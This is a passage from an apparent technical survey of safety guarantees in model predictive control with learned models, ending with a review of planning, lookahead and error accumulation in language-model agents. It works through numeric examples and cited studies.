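The proof goes one step at a time. If x is within its limits now, the next error is at most 0.15, so x is also within its limits at the next step. The proof is therefore not circular, even though the bound of 0.05 assumes what the proof sets out to show, that x stays within its limits.

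In tube MPC, a less accurate model leaves a smaller range of states and actions to plan with, but it doesn't shorten the horizon. In this example, the range of actions shrinks to nothing first. If the coefficient could be off by more than about 0.26, the feedback alone might need more than the available action of 0.5, and no plan would exist at any horizon.

Treating a wrong coefficient as a disturbance is more cautious than necessary, because it allows the coefficient to be 1.25 at one step and 1.15 at the next. Petrenz, Köhler and Borrelli (2025), in *Robust MPC for Uncertain Linear Systems*, therefore describe ordinary tube MPC as potentially too conservative for constant errors of this kind. In their method, the width of the tube depends on the plan. Applied to this example, the width s follows

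s′ = (0.5 + 0.05)s + 0.1 + 0.05|z|.

The width stays bounded because the factor in brackets is below 1. The width settles at 0.30 if the planned state stays at 0.7, and at 0.22 if it stays at zero. The planner can therefore use narrower margins near zero, where the wrong coefficient causes less error.

### What breaks when an assumption fails

The guarantee holds only if every error stays within the assumed bound. Suppose x = 1 and z₀ = 0.8, so the controller applies the full −0.5, and then a gust adds 0.4 when the assumed maximum is 0.1. The next state is 1.1, which breaks the limit and leaves the planner without a plan, because no permitted z₀ is within 0.2 of 1.1. Another full correction would bring x back to 0.82 if no further gust came, but the planner can't choose it, because every plan must satisfy the limits from the start. Rawlings and colleagues warn that such controllers are robust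 only to the uncertainty they were designed for, and may need separate systems for detecting faults and recovering safely.

When a disturbance has no firm bound, engineers can tighten the limits just enough for them to hold with, say, 99% probability. *Constraint-Tightening and Stability in Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (2015) shows that this does not guarantee recursive feasibility, because an unlikely disturbance can still lead to a state from which no plan satisfies the tightened limits. The paper adds a constraint on the first step of every plan, which ensures that even the worst disturbance leaves the system in a state from which another plan exists. This method still requires a bound on the worst disturbance.

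The terminal set must be invariant for the real system, including its errors. Suppose the road is wet and the car can brake at only 1.5 metres per second squared. At 10 metres per second and 25 metres from the wall, the car still satisfies the terminal condition v²/4 ≤ gap, but this no longer guarantees that it can stop. It now needs 33 metres, so it hits the wall at 5 metres per second.

The feedback must also reduce errors in the real system. A feedback rule learned by imitation may amplify them instead, even if it copies the expert almost perfectly.

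Finally, the guarantee assumes that the controller measures the state exactly. If the sensor in the scalar example can be off by 0.05, the feedback responds to the wrong value and can add as much as 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035 to the error at each step. The true state can then be 0.27 from the planned one instead of 0.2. If the planner still allows planned states up to 0.8, x could reach 1.07. Aswani and colleagues add the effect of bounded measurement noise to the disturbance, which restores the guarantee but widens the tube.

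### The price of the guarantee

A robust planner rejects some states and actions that would have been safe. If the car's designers allow for wet roads, the terminal condition becomes v²/3 ≤ gap. At its starting speed the car needs 33.3 metres to stop, so the planner finds no safe plan from 32 metres away, even though on a dry road the car could have stopped with seven metres to spare.

The controller must also be cautious when nothing goes wrong. In the scalar example, the tube takes up 20% of the permitted range of states and 28% of the available action. With the 0.05 error in the coefficient, these shares rise to 30% and 42%. A delivery robot with such a controller would keep further from walls than it usually needs to, and might stay out of a narrow corridor it could drive through safely almost every time.

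If the assumed disturbance is too large, a plan may exist from only a few states, or from none, as *Learning-based Rigid Tube Model Predictive Control* (2023) points out. Suppose the disturbance in the scalar example could be as large as 0.4. The feedback alone might then need an action of 0.56, which exceeds the limit of 0.5, so the planner would find no plan from any state. The problem is the choice of feedback rather than the disturbance itself, because a simple rule that pushes x towards zero as hard as necessary, within the same limit, would keep x between −0.5 and 0.5 for ever.

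*Receding-Horizon Control of Constrained Uncertain Linear Systems with Disturbances* (Chisci, Falugi and Zappa, 2002) studies the trade-off behind this choice, between starting from as many states as possible and ending as close as possible to the target. The table shows this trade-off for the scalar example, again with disturbances of up to 0.1.

| Feedback gain | Largest distance from the plan | Largest x the backup controller can handle alone | Planned steps needed to start from x = 1 |
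|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0 |
| −0.7 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 2 |
| −1.2 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 3 |

Gentle feedback works from every permitted state but leaves a wide tube. Strong feedback keeps the state close to the plan, but the backup controller reaches its action limit sooner, so the planner needs a longer horizon to bring the state into the terminal set.

Raković and Mayne choose the feedback that minimises a weighted sum of the shares of the state and action limits that the tube takes up. They tested this on a system with a position and a speed, each disturbed by up to 0.5. Even the best tube took up half of each state limit and 37% of the available action.

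### Nonlinear systems

In a linear system, the error depends only on the previous error and the disturbance, so a tube calculated once is valid around every plan. In a nonlinear system, the error also depends on the system's state. For example, the same steering error pushes a robot further off course at high speed than at low speed. Rawlings and colleagues consider it prohibitively difficult to find both a single feedback rule that steers every trajectory back to the plan and a fixed tube guaranteed to contain them all.

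One method uses two predictive controllers. The first plans a trajectory under tightened limits, and the second repeatedly replans to steer the real system back towards that trajectory. The tube is the set of states from which the total penalty for getting back is below some level, so its width varies along the trajectory. Calculating how much to tighten the limits is hard, so Rawlings and colleagues suggest choosing the amount by simulating many random disturbances. The original limits then hold with very high probability rather than certainty.

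The test used a simulated chemical reactor that had to move from a stable operating point to an unstable one. Across 100 random disturbances, the trajectories were less spread out than with standard MPC during the move, but the spread was the same once the reactor had arrived. The reactor also took somewhat longer to get there because the planner worked with a tighter limit on coolant flow. Retuning the second controller to respond more aggressively reduced the spread in both phases. The reactor never came near its state limits, so the test shows that control was more precise but not that it was safer.

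*A computationally efficient robust model predictive control framework for uncertain nonlinear systems* (2019) describes a method that predicts the width of the tube together with the plan. Its bound on the disturbance depends on the state, the action and the current width, so the planner can reduce the margins by choosing a route where the model is more reliable. The proof again shifts the old plan by one step and shows that the tube around the new plan is no wider than the old one at any point they share. This preserves recursive feasibility, but designers still have to supply a valid bound on the disturbance and a terminal condition that covers both the state and the tube's width.

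## What safety guarantees remain when the model is learned

Robust MPC can guarantee safety only if the designer supplies an error bound that always holds, and data alone cannot provide one. Suppose the delivery robot has recorded 1,000 disturbances, all from the same source. The chance that the next one is larger than all of them is 1 in 1,001, because each of the 1,001 is equally likely to be the largest. More data lowers that chance but never to zero, and the calculation applies only while the robot keeps driving under the same conditions. Some engineers therefore take the bound from outside the data and use learning only where a mistake can't invalidate it. Others accept a guarantee that holds with some probability.

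### Separate models for performance and safety

The controller that Aswani and colleagues proposed in 2011 keeps a simple linear model with a known limit on its error and a learned model that improves as data comes in. The planner tries the same actions in both. It uses the learned model to predict how well a plan will perform, and the linear model, with tightened constraints, to check whether the plan is safe. The proof of recursive feasibility doesn't involve the learned model, so the guarantee holds however bad that model is. If the delivery robot's learned model wrongly predicts that a corridor is quick, the robot will waste time there, but it will still leave itself room to stop.

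The safety limits are set without the learned model, even though it is the better one, because nobody has proved that its correction is right, and a correction that could be wrong increases the worst-case error. In the scalar example with an uncertain coefficient, the simple model is off by at most 0.15 per step. A learned model that adds a correction of up to 0.05 in either direction could be off by 0.20. The planned state would then have to stay within 0.60 of zero instead of 0.70.

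The drawback is that learning never loosens the limits, so a robot with a cautious bound stays just as cautious no matter how many trips it makes. The designer also has to find the bound. Aswani and colleagues point out that one exists whenever the unmodelled part of the dynamics is continuous and the states and actions are limited, but this does not establish how large it is. They suggest calculating it from the errors left after fitting the model, which brings back the problem of relying on data.

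### Ruling out models with data

Petrenz and colleagues also start from trusted bounds, but their controller uses data to narrow them. In the scalar example, the coefficient lies between 1.15 and 1.25, and the disturbance is at most 0.1. Suppose the state is 1, the controller applies −0.5, and the next state is 0.83. The coefficient and the disturbance must then add up to 1.33, so the coefficient is at least 1.23, which rules out four-fifths of the range. If the next state had been 0.70, the sum would have been 1.20, and the whole range would still have been possible. Observations near x = 0 also rule out nothing, because the coefficient hardly affects the next state there.

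The range can only shrink and always contains the true value, so the guarantee remains deterministic. The controller also learns its terminal set, the states where a plan may end. This set can include every state in an earlier plan, together with the tube around it, because each already has a safe continuation.

In a simulation of a mass on a spring, an older method that adapted its model but not its terminal set needed a planning horizon of at least 22 steps to find any plan. With 25 steps, its cost was 159 after 20 repetitions of the task. The new method reached 140 with 12 steps and less than a third of the computing time, while a controller that knew the true parameters reached 135. Experience let the new method plan about half as far ahead without weakening the guarantee. Six steps were too few and raised the cost to 161.

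These guarantees require linear dynamics, correct initial bounds and constant parameters. Suppose the robot's controller has narrowed its range for the braking rate to values typical of a dry floor. If someone then mops the ramp, the true rate falls outside that range and the proof no longer applies.

### Estimating the disturbances from samples

A prior bound can be correct but too wide to allow any plan, like the disturbance limit of 0.4 in the scalar example. If all the recorded disturbances lie between −0.1 and 0.1, using that range instead might allow a plan, but it wouldn't guarantee safety, because later disturbances could fall outside it.

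*Learning-based Rigid Tube Model Predictive Control* describes a way to learn the disturbance set for linear systems with several variables. The controller starts with a prior disturbance set, then shrinks and shifts it until it only just contains all the sampled disturbances. The tube shrinks and shifts in the same way, so the controller doesn't have to recompute it from scratch. Whenever a new disturbance falls outside the learned set, the controller enlarges the set to include it.

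Let ε be the probability that a new disturbance falls outside the learned set. With n independent samples and n_x state variables, the paper's theorem guarantees with confidence 1 − γ that

ε ≤ 1.58 × (ln(1/γ) + n_x)/n.

For two state variables and 99.5% confidence, ε is about 11.5/n, where n is the number of samples, so ε = 0.001 requires about 11,500 samples. (The paper's table gives lower values because of a misplaced bracket.) If the planner has a safe plan now, it will have one at the next step with probability at least 1 − ε. The usual proof applies as long as the next disturbance falls inside the learned set. If it falls outside, the tube widens and the planner may not find a plan.

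*Learning-based Homothetic Tube MPC* (Gao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) lets the set shrink by different amounts in different directions and lets the width of the tube vary along the plan. The closer fit leaves the planner more room but requires estimating more numbers from the same data. In the paper's example, 10,000 samples gave ε = 0.0017 at 95% confidence. The paper also proves that if the learned set ever contains every possible disturbance, and a plan exists at that point, then a plan will always exist from then on, although the controller cannot detect when the set contains every possible disturbance.

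Both papers tested their controllers on a simulated car following another car, where the leader's acceleration counts as part of the disturbance. With the rigid tube and 10 samples, 84% of 300 runs stayed within the limits for all 20 steps. With 100 samples, every run did, although the theorem's upper bound on the failure rate was about 90%. The bound is pessimistic partly because a disturbance outside the learned set removes the guarantee but usually doesn't push the car past its limits. However, the simulation drew the leader's acceleration independently at every step. A real driver who brakes hard keeps braking, and the samples may not include any hard braking.

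### How small failure probabilities accumulate

A guarantee for the next step is much weaker than one for a whole run. If each step fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in N steps is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The table applies this to the delivery robot, which takes two steps per second.

| Failure probability per step | 20 steps (10 seconds) | 1,000 steps (about 8 minutes) | 57,600 steps (8 hours) |
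|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 18% | over 99.9% | almost 100% |
| 0.001 | 2% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.00001 | 0.02% | 1% | 44% |
| 0.0000001 | 0.0002% | 0.01% | 0.6% |

If the failure probability is 0.001 per step, the guarantee would probably fail within about the first ten minutes. To keep the risk below 1% over an eight-hour shift, the failure probability per step must be below about 0.00000017. By the rigid-tube formula, that would take 66 million samples, or more than a year of non-stop driving.

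The chance of a failure during a run depends heavily on whether failures at different steps are independent. If they cluster, for instance because they all happen on wet days, most runs have none and a few have many. With a failure probability of p = 0.001 at each step, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 steps could be anywhere from 0.1% to 100%, depending on how the failures cluster, and a per-step guarantee doesn't determine where in that range the robot is.

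The requirement is easier to meet for a single quantity, such as the size of a speed error. If past and future errors come from the same source, the chance that none of the next N exceeds the largest of n past ones is n/(n + N). Recordings from 99 shifts would therefore give 99% confidence that no error in the hundredth exceeds the largest recorded. A delivery company could collect that much data, but the result holds only if nothing about the building, the robot or its policy changes in the meantime.

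### Learning the width of the tube

In a nonlinear system, even with a good estimate of the disturbances, we still have to work out how wide the tube will become. Fan, Agha-mohammadi and Theodorou (2020), in *Deep Learning Tubes for Tube MPC*, trained a neural network to predict the tube's width at the next step directly from its current width, the planned state and the planned action.

For a 95% tube, the training loss penalises a centimetre too narrow 19 times as much as a centimetre too wide, so the loss is lowest when 95% of the real deviations fit inside. A second term penalises the network if a narrower tube now leads to a wider one later, because the proof of recursive feasibility requires that this never happens. The tube also widens in unfamiliar places, by an amount the designers set by hand.

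Fan and colleagues' theorem states that the planner always has a plan and that the constraints hold with the chosen probability at each step. But the proof reuses the old plan, which works only if the new state lies inside the predicted tube, and the chance of that is 95% at each step. If the steps were independent, the argument would hold throughout a 20-step run only 36% of the time.

Fan and colleagues also found that the learned tubes were slightly too narrow compared with bounds they had calculated for a simple system. They attribute this to the training data, which rarely contained the worst sequences of disturbances. More data of the same kind would help only slowly, because those sequences are rare by definition.

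### Calibrating a margin for each prediction step

Conformal prediction is a simpler way to turn errors into margins. It works with any model and any shape of error distribution, provided that future errors resemble the ones used for calibration. Xu, Zhi and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Differentiable Predictive Control with Probabilistic Constraint-Satisfaction Guarantees for Building Demand Response*, used it to control the heating in a simulated block of four flats. The controller had to keep eight zones between 19 and 24 °C at the lowest cost, planning an hour ahead in four 15-minute steps.

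To set the margins, they ran the learned model on its own predictions over held-out recordings and noted the largest temperature error in any zone at each step. The margin for a step is roughly the 99th percentile of these errors. They tested the method on MPC and on two neural-network policies, one trained inside a fixed model and one trained together with its model. They chose settings that would push all three towards the temperature limits.

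| Controller | Margins for steps 1 to 4 (°C) | Violations without margins (degree-hours) | Violations with margins (degree-hours) | Increase in electricity bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPC | 1.12, 1.63, 2.04, 2.35 | 15.3 | 0.09 | 3% |
| Policy with a fixed model | 1.67, 1.84, 1.95, 2.07 | 55.4 | 0 | 25% |
| Policy and model trained together | 1.17, 1.73, 2.09, 2.35 | 277.1 | 0 | 25% |

The margins worked well in this one simulated week of January weather, but they left little of the permitted temperature range for longer plans. That range is only 5 °C wide, so a margin of 2.35 °C on each side leaves 0.3 °C, and a margin of 2.5 °C leaves nothing. Xu and colleagues trained 80 versions of the joint model and policy with different settings. Some of the range remained at every step in 76 versions with four-step plans, 35 with six-step plans and 4 with eight-step plans. With the fixed models,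 whose training focused on errors over several steps, some of the range remained at all three plan lengths. Giving those errors more weight in the joint training also helped.

The margins keep growing because they measure the error of uncorrected predictions, whereas feedback keeps the width of a tube bounded. A calibrated margin could also level off if it were based on recordings of how far a system with a tracking controller strays from the plan.

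Xu and colleagues calculated a certificate, which is a lower bound on the probability that the building stays within its limits. It covers only the next step, because the controller then measures the temperatures and plans again. For the jointly trained versions, the median certificate was 81% and the best was 86%. For the policies with a fixed model, the median was zero, even though the one in the table had no violations. A certificate of 86% per step guarantees practically nothing over the 96 steps in a day. The method also has no terminal set, so it doesn't guarantee that a feasible plan will exist at the next step.

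### Filtering the actions of a learned policy

A predictive safety filter separates safety from performance. A learned policy proposes an action, and the filter uses model predictive control (MPC) to search for a plan that starts with that action, satisfies all the constraints and ends in a safe terminal set. If it finds one, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the filter changes the action as little as it can to make a safe plan possible. If it still finds no plan, it can follow the rest of the previous one.

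The car travels at 10 metres per second and needs 25 metres to stop. If it is 40 metres from the wall and its policy proposes to cruise for another second, the filter allows this because 30 metres will remain. At 32 metres, cruising for another second would leave only 22, so the filter makes the car brake gently instead. The policy can be anything, even a half-trained network that is still exploring, because the guarantee depends only on the filter's model and terminal set.

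Frauenknecht and colleagues note that most such filters use either hand-built models, which take expertise to build, or Gaussian processes, a statistical method that scales poorly to large datasets. In 2026 their group developed two filters that instead use ensembles of neural networks, building on Infoprop's way of separating real randomness from model error.

UPSi plans at every step, like a conventional filter. It calculates which states the system could reach under the ensemble's predictions and constrains the plan to stay where the networks agree. Frauenknecht and colleagues describe this calculation as rigorous, but it assumes the ensemble is unbiased wherever the networks agree. They tested a simplified version during training and report a "substantial reduction" in failures, but their overview gives no figure.

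Dyna-SAuR learns the filter as a second policy, which avoids solving a planning problem at every step. The designer defines what counts as a failure and supplies some initial data. Dyna-SAuR then trains the filter in long Infoprop rollouts to replace each proposed action with the closest one that avoids both failures and uncertain regions. As the robot collects more data, the uncertain regions shrink and the filter intervenes less.

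Dyna-SAuR had about a hundredth as many failures as methods that only keep expected failures below a set limit. Frauenknecht and colleagues state that it gives no rigorous guarantee, because it learns from a sample of rollouts that may not include a dangerous situation it later meets. A hundredfold reduction would turn 1,000 crashes during training into 10, which could be acceptable for a small robot but not for a car among pedestrians.

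Neither filter can check for a hazard that its model leaves out. *Towards Safe World Models* warns that models trained to predict only what matters for the task may drop facts that matter for safety. For example, if the robot's model predicts travel times but not people, no filter built on that model will protect people.

### A new policy changes the errors

Xu and colleagues calibrated their margins on recordings in which another controller chose the thermostat settings, then applied those margins to new policies. Their guarantee assumes that changing the controller doesn't affect the model's errors. The change probably did little harm in the test week, which had almost no violations, but it can do serious harm in other cases.

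Suppose the delivery robot drove its recorded trips at one metre per second, and 99% of its position errors were below 10 centimetres. Under a new policy, it drives at two metres per second, which doubles every error. The 10-centimetre margin now covers only errors that used to be below 5 centimetres. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the failure probability rises from 1% to about 20% per step, although the model and the margin are the same.

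Recalibrating on data from the new policy would fix this, but wider margins change the policy again, so the engineer may have to recalibrate several times. DAgger collects data in rounds for the same reason. Model exploitation makes the problem worse when the agent uses a planner. Aswani and colleagues' guarantee avoids the problem because its error bound covers every permitted state and action, whichever policy is in control.

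### Exploring beyond the data

An agent that avoids every uncertain state can't learn much about those states. UPSi and Dyna-SAuR therefore let the agent work near the edge of the region it knows, where the networks still agree well enough. Data collected there extends the region a little, so the agent can go further. The delivery robot could map a new corridor this way, a few metres at a time, but it might never reach a safe room beyond a stretch of floor that stays uncertain.

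The agent also needs some safe data before it starts. The filter learns from the first trips, so a person or a simple trusted controller has to supervise them instead.

Both filters also rely on disagreement between the networks, so they would allow an unsafe speed on a wet floor if all the networks failed to predict the loss of grip. A prior bound that allowed for wet floors would prevent this, but it would also make driving slower on dry floors.

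### Hazards beyond the reliable horizon

A filter also needs a rule for when its model stops being reliable before the danger has passed. On the ramp, the loaded robot needs sixteen steps to stop from two metres per second. If the model is reliable for only ten steps (five seconds), the filter can't confirm that the robot will stop in time.

If the filter checks only the first ten steps, it will approve plans that end at full speed just in front of a door. If it treats the end of the reliable horizon as a failure, as Dyna-SAuR treats uncertain regions, it will approve only speeds from which the robot can stop within five seconds. At the same braking rate, the limit is 1.25 metres per second. An unreliable model then makes the robot slower rather than less safe. A more accurate model would raise the limit, as would a terminal set based on a separately measured braking rate.

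Stopping doesn't help with some hazards. If the robot drives deep into a new wing with a low battery, the danger may be hundreds of steps away, and braking will only leave it stranded. The filter would need a terminal set of states from which the robot can still reach a charger. The robot could build this set from completed trips, much as Petrenz and colleagues' controller does from earlier plans. But their proof covers only linear systems, and the robot has no completed trips in a new wing.

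## Lookahead and replanning in language-model agents

Agents built on large language models also plan, act and observe in a loop. Software gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a web search or a database query. The model writes a tool call, and the software runs it and adds the result to the text the model reads before its next call. For these agents, the state of the world is a set of files, a database or a half-finished booking rather than a position and a speed. It is harder to say what counts as a small error here, because one wrong digit in an account number can do more damage than a page of clumsy text.

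### Where the predictions come from

The simplest way for a language-model agent to look ahead is to prompt the model to predict the result of an action. This needs no training data and works for any goal that people can put into words. *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models* (Song and Cai, 2026) describes a typical failure in which an agent predicts that a door will open, does not check, and plans its way through the next room while the door is still shut.

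A separate predictor, trained on recorded transitions, can catch some of these mistakes. Song and Cai added one that predicts how each possible action would change the status of the subtasks in a plan. Their software compares these predictions with the language model's. If the two overlap very little, the language model revises its prediction or its action, and if they overlap moderately, the software rates the action as riskier. This combination completed 83.8% of tasks, compared with 66.8% for a language-model agent that only replanned. However, the tests replaced the language model with a simulator built to reproduce the choices and mistakes of GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the result may not hold for current agents.

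The language model can also write a program that simulates the environment. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026), a person describes the rules in plain language and the model turns them into code. The software accepts the code only if it runs without breaking certain conditions that must always hold. The agent then makes predictions by running the program. On three small simulated worlds, the programs exactly reproduced all 24 test rollouts of 20 steps. A language model that predicted each state directly reproduced none, and its first mistake came on average at step 1.4 in one world and step 11.2 in another.

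Schwoebel and colleagues then used both kinds of prediction for planning. The test world was a software project in which technical debt, meaning shortcuts that have to be fixed later, causes bugs. The score after 12 steps was the number of features shipped, minus the number of bugs, minus half the debt.

| How the agent chose its actions | Steps of lookahead | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Lookahead through the program | 3 | 7.5 |
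| Lookahead through the real environment | 3 | 7.5 |
| A fixed rule, with no model | none | 5.0 |
| Random actions | none | 3.8 |
| Lookahead through the language model's predictions | 2 | 0.0 |

Looking ahead with the language model was worse than acting at random. Formatting may have caused some of the damage. Whenever the software could not parse the model's reply as a state, it treated the action as having changed nothing, and the experiment did not record how often this happened. Schwoebel and colleagues argue that planning through an unverified model did harm whatever the source of the errors. That is true of this setup, but if most of the bad predictions came from unreadable replies, a better output format might remove much of the harm.

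The comparison was also uneven because the language model looked only two steps ahead. Its predictions took 86 seconds per episode, compared with 0.03 seconds for the program, which made looking further impractical. It was a seven-billion-parameter model running on a laptop, far weaker than the best models of 2026. The score of zero is therefore good evidence that bad predictions can be worse than none, but it is not much of a guide to how well a leading model would predict.

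### When the agent has to infer the rules

A correct program has a one-step error of zero, so an agent can trust it over any horizon. Any error comes from the rules or from their translation into code, and the acceptance checks don't establish that either is right. In one test, every program from a three-billion-parameter model passed the checks, but none handled every case correctly. Programs from the seven-billion-parameter model predicted every test case correctly with four interacting rules, but only 53% with eight and 15% with sixteen.

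Code lost most of its advantage when the language model wasn't given the rules. Given only recordings of random actions in the software project, the model wrote programs that were right in 43% of test cases. Two larger models did no better, because random actions rarely built up enough debt to show how debt turns into bugs. Schwoebel and colleagues then chose actions that would best distinguish between 108 candidate sets of rules. This identified the correct set in all five trials, after about 11 actions on average, while random actions failed in two of the five.

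Video games are a harder test. In *Mind-Studio*, Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model write simulators of Atari games from recorded play, together with a short file describing the scene and the controls. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a maze game with ropes, ladders and moving skulls, the simulator predicted the player's exact position eight frames later for 48.7% of the agent's chosen actions, compared with 0.3% for an earlier method. An agent that used these predictions reached five of eight subgoals. A model that is wrong about half the time can therefore still be useful when the agent looks only a fraction of a second ahead and then observes the real game.

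A wrong rule in a program produces the same mistake every time the rule applies. Having the language model write several programs and comparing them can reveal such mistakes. When Schwoebel and colleagues did this with 30 programs, disagreement with the majority identified every error and raised no false alarms. But if an ambiguous rule leads every program to make the same mistake, the comparison will miss it, just as an ensemble of neural networks can share a bias.

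### Showing only confident predictions

An agent can also discard predictions that seem unreliable. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning*, built a system called WorldEvolver that does this. Neither the agent nor its world model receives any further training. Instead, the system keeps a record of what happened after earlier actions and a list of rules drawn from its wrong predictions. For each action, it does the following:

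1. The agent proposes an action.
2. WorldEvolver finds the five past actions whose wording is most similar, and gives the world model their results and the list of rules.
3. The world model, which is also a language model, predicts what the agent will observe next.
4. WorldEvolver calculates a confidence score, which is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the world model gave to each token (word fragment) of its prediction.
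5. If the score is above a threshold, the agent sees the prediction and may change its action. Otherwise it sees nothing.
6. The agent acts, and WorldEvolver stores the result and updates its rules if the prediction was wrong.

The tests used two text-based environments, ALFWorld for household tasks and ScienceWorld for simple science experiments. An agent counted as successful if it completed a task in at least one of five attempts. The table gives success rates for one of the two types of agent tested.

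| Environment and language model | No predictions | Every WorldEvolver prediction | Only confident WorldEvolver predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, Gemma 4 26B | 23.9% | 24.6% | 26.1% |
| ALFWorld, GPT-5.4 mini | 49.3% | 43.3% | 50.8% |
| ScienceWorld, Gemma 4 26B | 44.4% | 46.7% | 52.2% |
| ScienceWorld, GPT-5.4 mini | 65.6% | 62.2% | 63.3% |

Across both types of agent, agents did better with filtered predictions than with no predictions in six of eight comparisons, and better with unfiltered predictions in four. With two earlier methods of supplying predictions, they did worse than with none in 15 of 16 comparisons. Filtering therefore seems to prevent some harm, but the evidence that predictions improve performance is weaker. GPT-5.4 mini improved in only two of its four comparisons, and the confidence intervals overlapped in all four.

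Better predictions had little effect on planning. When Zhang and colleagues cleared WorldEvolver's memory before each ScienceWorld trajectory, Gemma's share of exactly correct predictions fell from 52% to 21%. In a similar planning test without the filter, clearing the memory before each task lowered the success rate by only 1.1 percentage points. A wrong prediction matters only if it changes the agent's action, and the agent can often correct the mistake once it sees the real result. One-step accuracy was also a poor guide to planning success in models of images.

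Like other measures of uncertainty that come from the model itself, the confidence score can be high when the prediction is false. It reflects how probable the wording is, so it also falls when a correct prediction can be phrased in several equally good ways. The filter may therefore hide useful predictions as well as bad ones.

### Whole plans or one step at a time

Many agents read the result of each tool call before choosing the next. Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, compared this approach with writing the whole plan in advance and replanning only if a call returns no valid result. The agents had to answer questions by searching databases or Wikipedia, for example by looking up Instagram's parent company and then comparing its number of employees with Google's.

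The two methods were about equally accurate. Across 20 combinations of language model and dataset, planning step by step did better in nine and worse in eleven, usually by less than three percentage points. But it used 1.3 to 4.7 times as many input tokens, because the model has to process the instructions and tool descriptions again before every call. Plans with longer chains of dependent calls failed more often under both methods.

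There were large exceptions in both directions. On sets of several questions at once, step-by-step planning raised the accuracy of Qwen3-235B from 52% to 62%. On one database task, it lowered the accuracy of Gemini 3 Flash from 75% to 58%. Gemini often repeated a call that had just failed. On the sets of questions, it repeated an identical call in 45.5% of cases when planning step by step, but in 5.9% when it wrote whole plans. Otani and colleagues suggest that having to rewrite the rest of the plan may lead the model to change its approach, while choosing a single next step makes it easy to try the same thing again.

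The two agents differed both in how far ahead they planned and in how often they used new observations, so the experiment can't separate these effects. The study did not include a third option, model predictive control, which makes long plans but replans at every step.

Replanning only on failure works when failures are easy to detect. The agent makes a new plan when a search returns nothing, but keeps the old one when the search returns a different person with the same name. Mistakes in these tasks also did little harm, because lookups don't change the database and a bad call wasted only time and tokens. Otani and colleagues limit their conclusion to well-defined tasks of this kind and expect step-by-step planning to remain useful where the agent has to explore.

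Websites are less predictable. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) tested three small language models from 2025 on 104 tasks on live sites. GPT-5 nano's plans left out only about 4% of the steps that human experts considered essential. The main difficulty was carrying out the steps, such as finding and clicking the right element on a page. One round of replanning clearly improved success, even though the revised plans resembled the human ones less closely. The benefit probably came from what the agent had learned about the site on its first attempt.

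### The independent-error formula as a null model

A common argument against long tasks is that small chances of error compound over many steps. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the task, it completes n steps with probability p^n. With p = 0.99 and n = 100, this is about 37%. The argument resembles the analysis of imitation with discrete actions, where the danger also begins at the first mistake.

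Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used the same formula to make a more optimistic point in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. An agent with per-step accuracy p can complete ln s/ln p steps with success rate s. At a 50% success rate, that is 69 steps when p = 0.99 and 693 steps when p = 0.999. An accuracy gain of less than one percentage point, which would look negligible on a single-step test, therefore lets the agent complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate.

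The formula assumes that p is the same at every step, that errors are independent, and that the agent never recovers from an error. It is best treated as a null model, a simple prediction that is informative when it fails. Sinha and colleagues call these assumptions simplifications, and their experiments contradict the first.

In one experiment, language models received a list of words, each with a number attached, and had to keep a running total as new words came in. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best model tested, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching step 15 without a mistake. Accuracy on individual steps also fell as the task went on.

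To find out why accuracy fell over successive steps, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of the models' earlier answers. Even when every earlier answer was correct, accuracy was lower at step 100 than at the start, so the length of the text was part of the problem. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more wrong answers. The models were apparently continuing the pattern of mistakes in the record, and larger models were affected too.

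If an agent's error rate rises steadily with the length of the task, from 1% to 3% over 100 steps, its chance of a flawless run is about 13%, compared with 37% at a constant 1%. Seeing its own mistakes does not change that chance, because this effect starts only after the first mistake. It matters for tasks in which the agent could otherwise have recovered.

Models that reason in writing before they answer did not show this effect, and they could carry out far more steps in a single reply. In September 2025, the best of them, GPT-5, managed over 2,100 steps, and the runner-up, Claude 4 Sonnet, managed 432. Adding numbers is a much narrower task than running a software project, but the difference between models shows that the rise in errors is not inevitable in language models.

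### Clusters of errors and recovery

The other two assumptions concern what happens around a mistake. Song and Cai (2027), in *World Model Science*, reconstructed what an agent appeared to take for granted at each step and measured how far this was from the true state of the task. In a simulated customer-service job for an online shop, the errors came in clusters. A model with independent errors and the same average error rate predicted too few long runs of errors. A model in which the agent switches between good and bad conditions, and tends to stay in whichever it is in, fitted the data better.

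A model of this kind can also include recovery. Suppose an agent has a 0.01 probability of going off track at each step and, once off track, a 0.1 probability of getting back on track at each step. After 100 steps, it is about 91% likely to be on track, and this figure barely falls as the task gets longer. If the chance of recovery drops to 0.01, perhaps because the agent's own mistakes mislead it, the figure is 57%. With no recovery, it is 37%, as in the original formula. Recovery makes errors level off instead of growing, as a stretch factor L below 1 does in a physical system.

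Song and Cai found that agents in household tasks soon abandoned their wrong beliefs about the environment, although they often lost correct ones too. They also report that errors remained bounded, but their scale has a maximum value, so even an agent whose picture of the task is completely wrong would have a bounded error.

An agent can also be badly wrong without making any visible mistake. On a set of general research tasks, the gap between how valid the agent's individual actions were and how accurate its overall picture was grew widest when it drew intermediate conclusions. Each action was reasonable given the agent's assumptions, but those assumptions were mostly false. A system that replans only when a tool call fails would not replan in such cases.

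Recovery also depends on the software around the model. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) report that the same model completes longer tasks when its software manages memory, retries and error handling better. The chance of success therefore depends on both the model and its software, though a single value of p might suggest that it depends on the model alone. Chen, Wang and Qu also note that models don't reliably correct their own reasoning without outside evidence, such as a test result.

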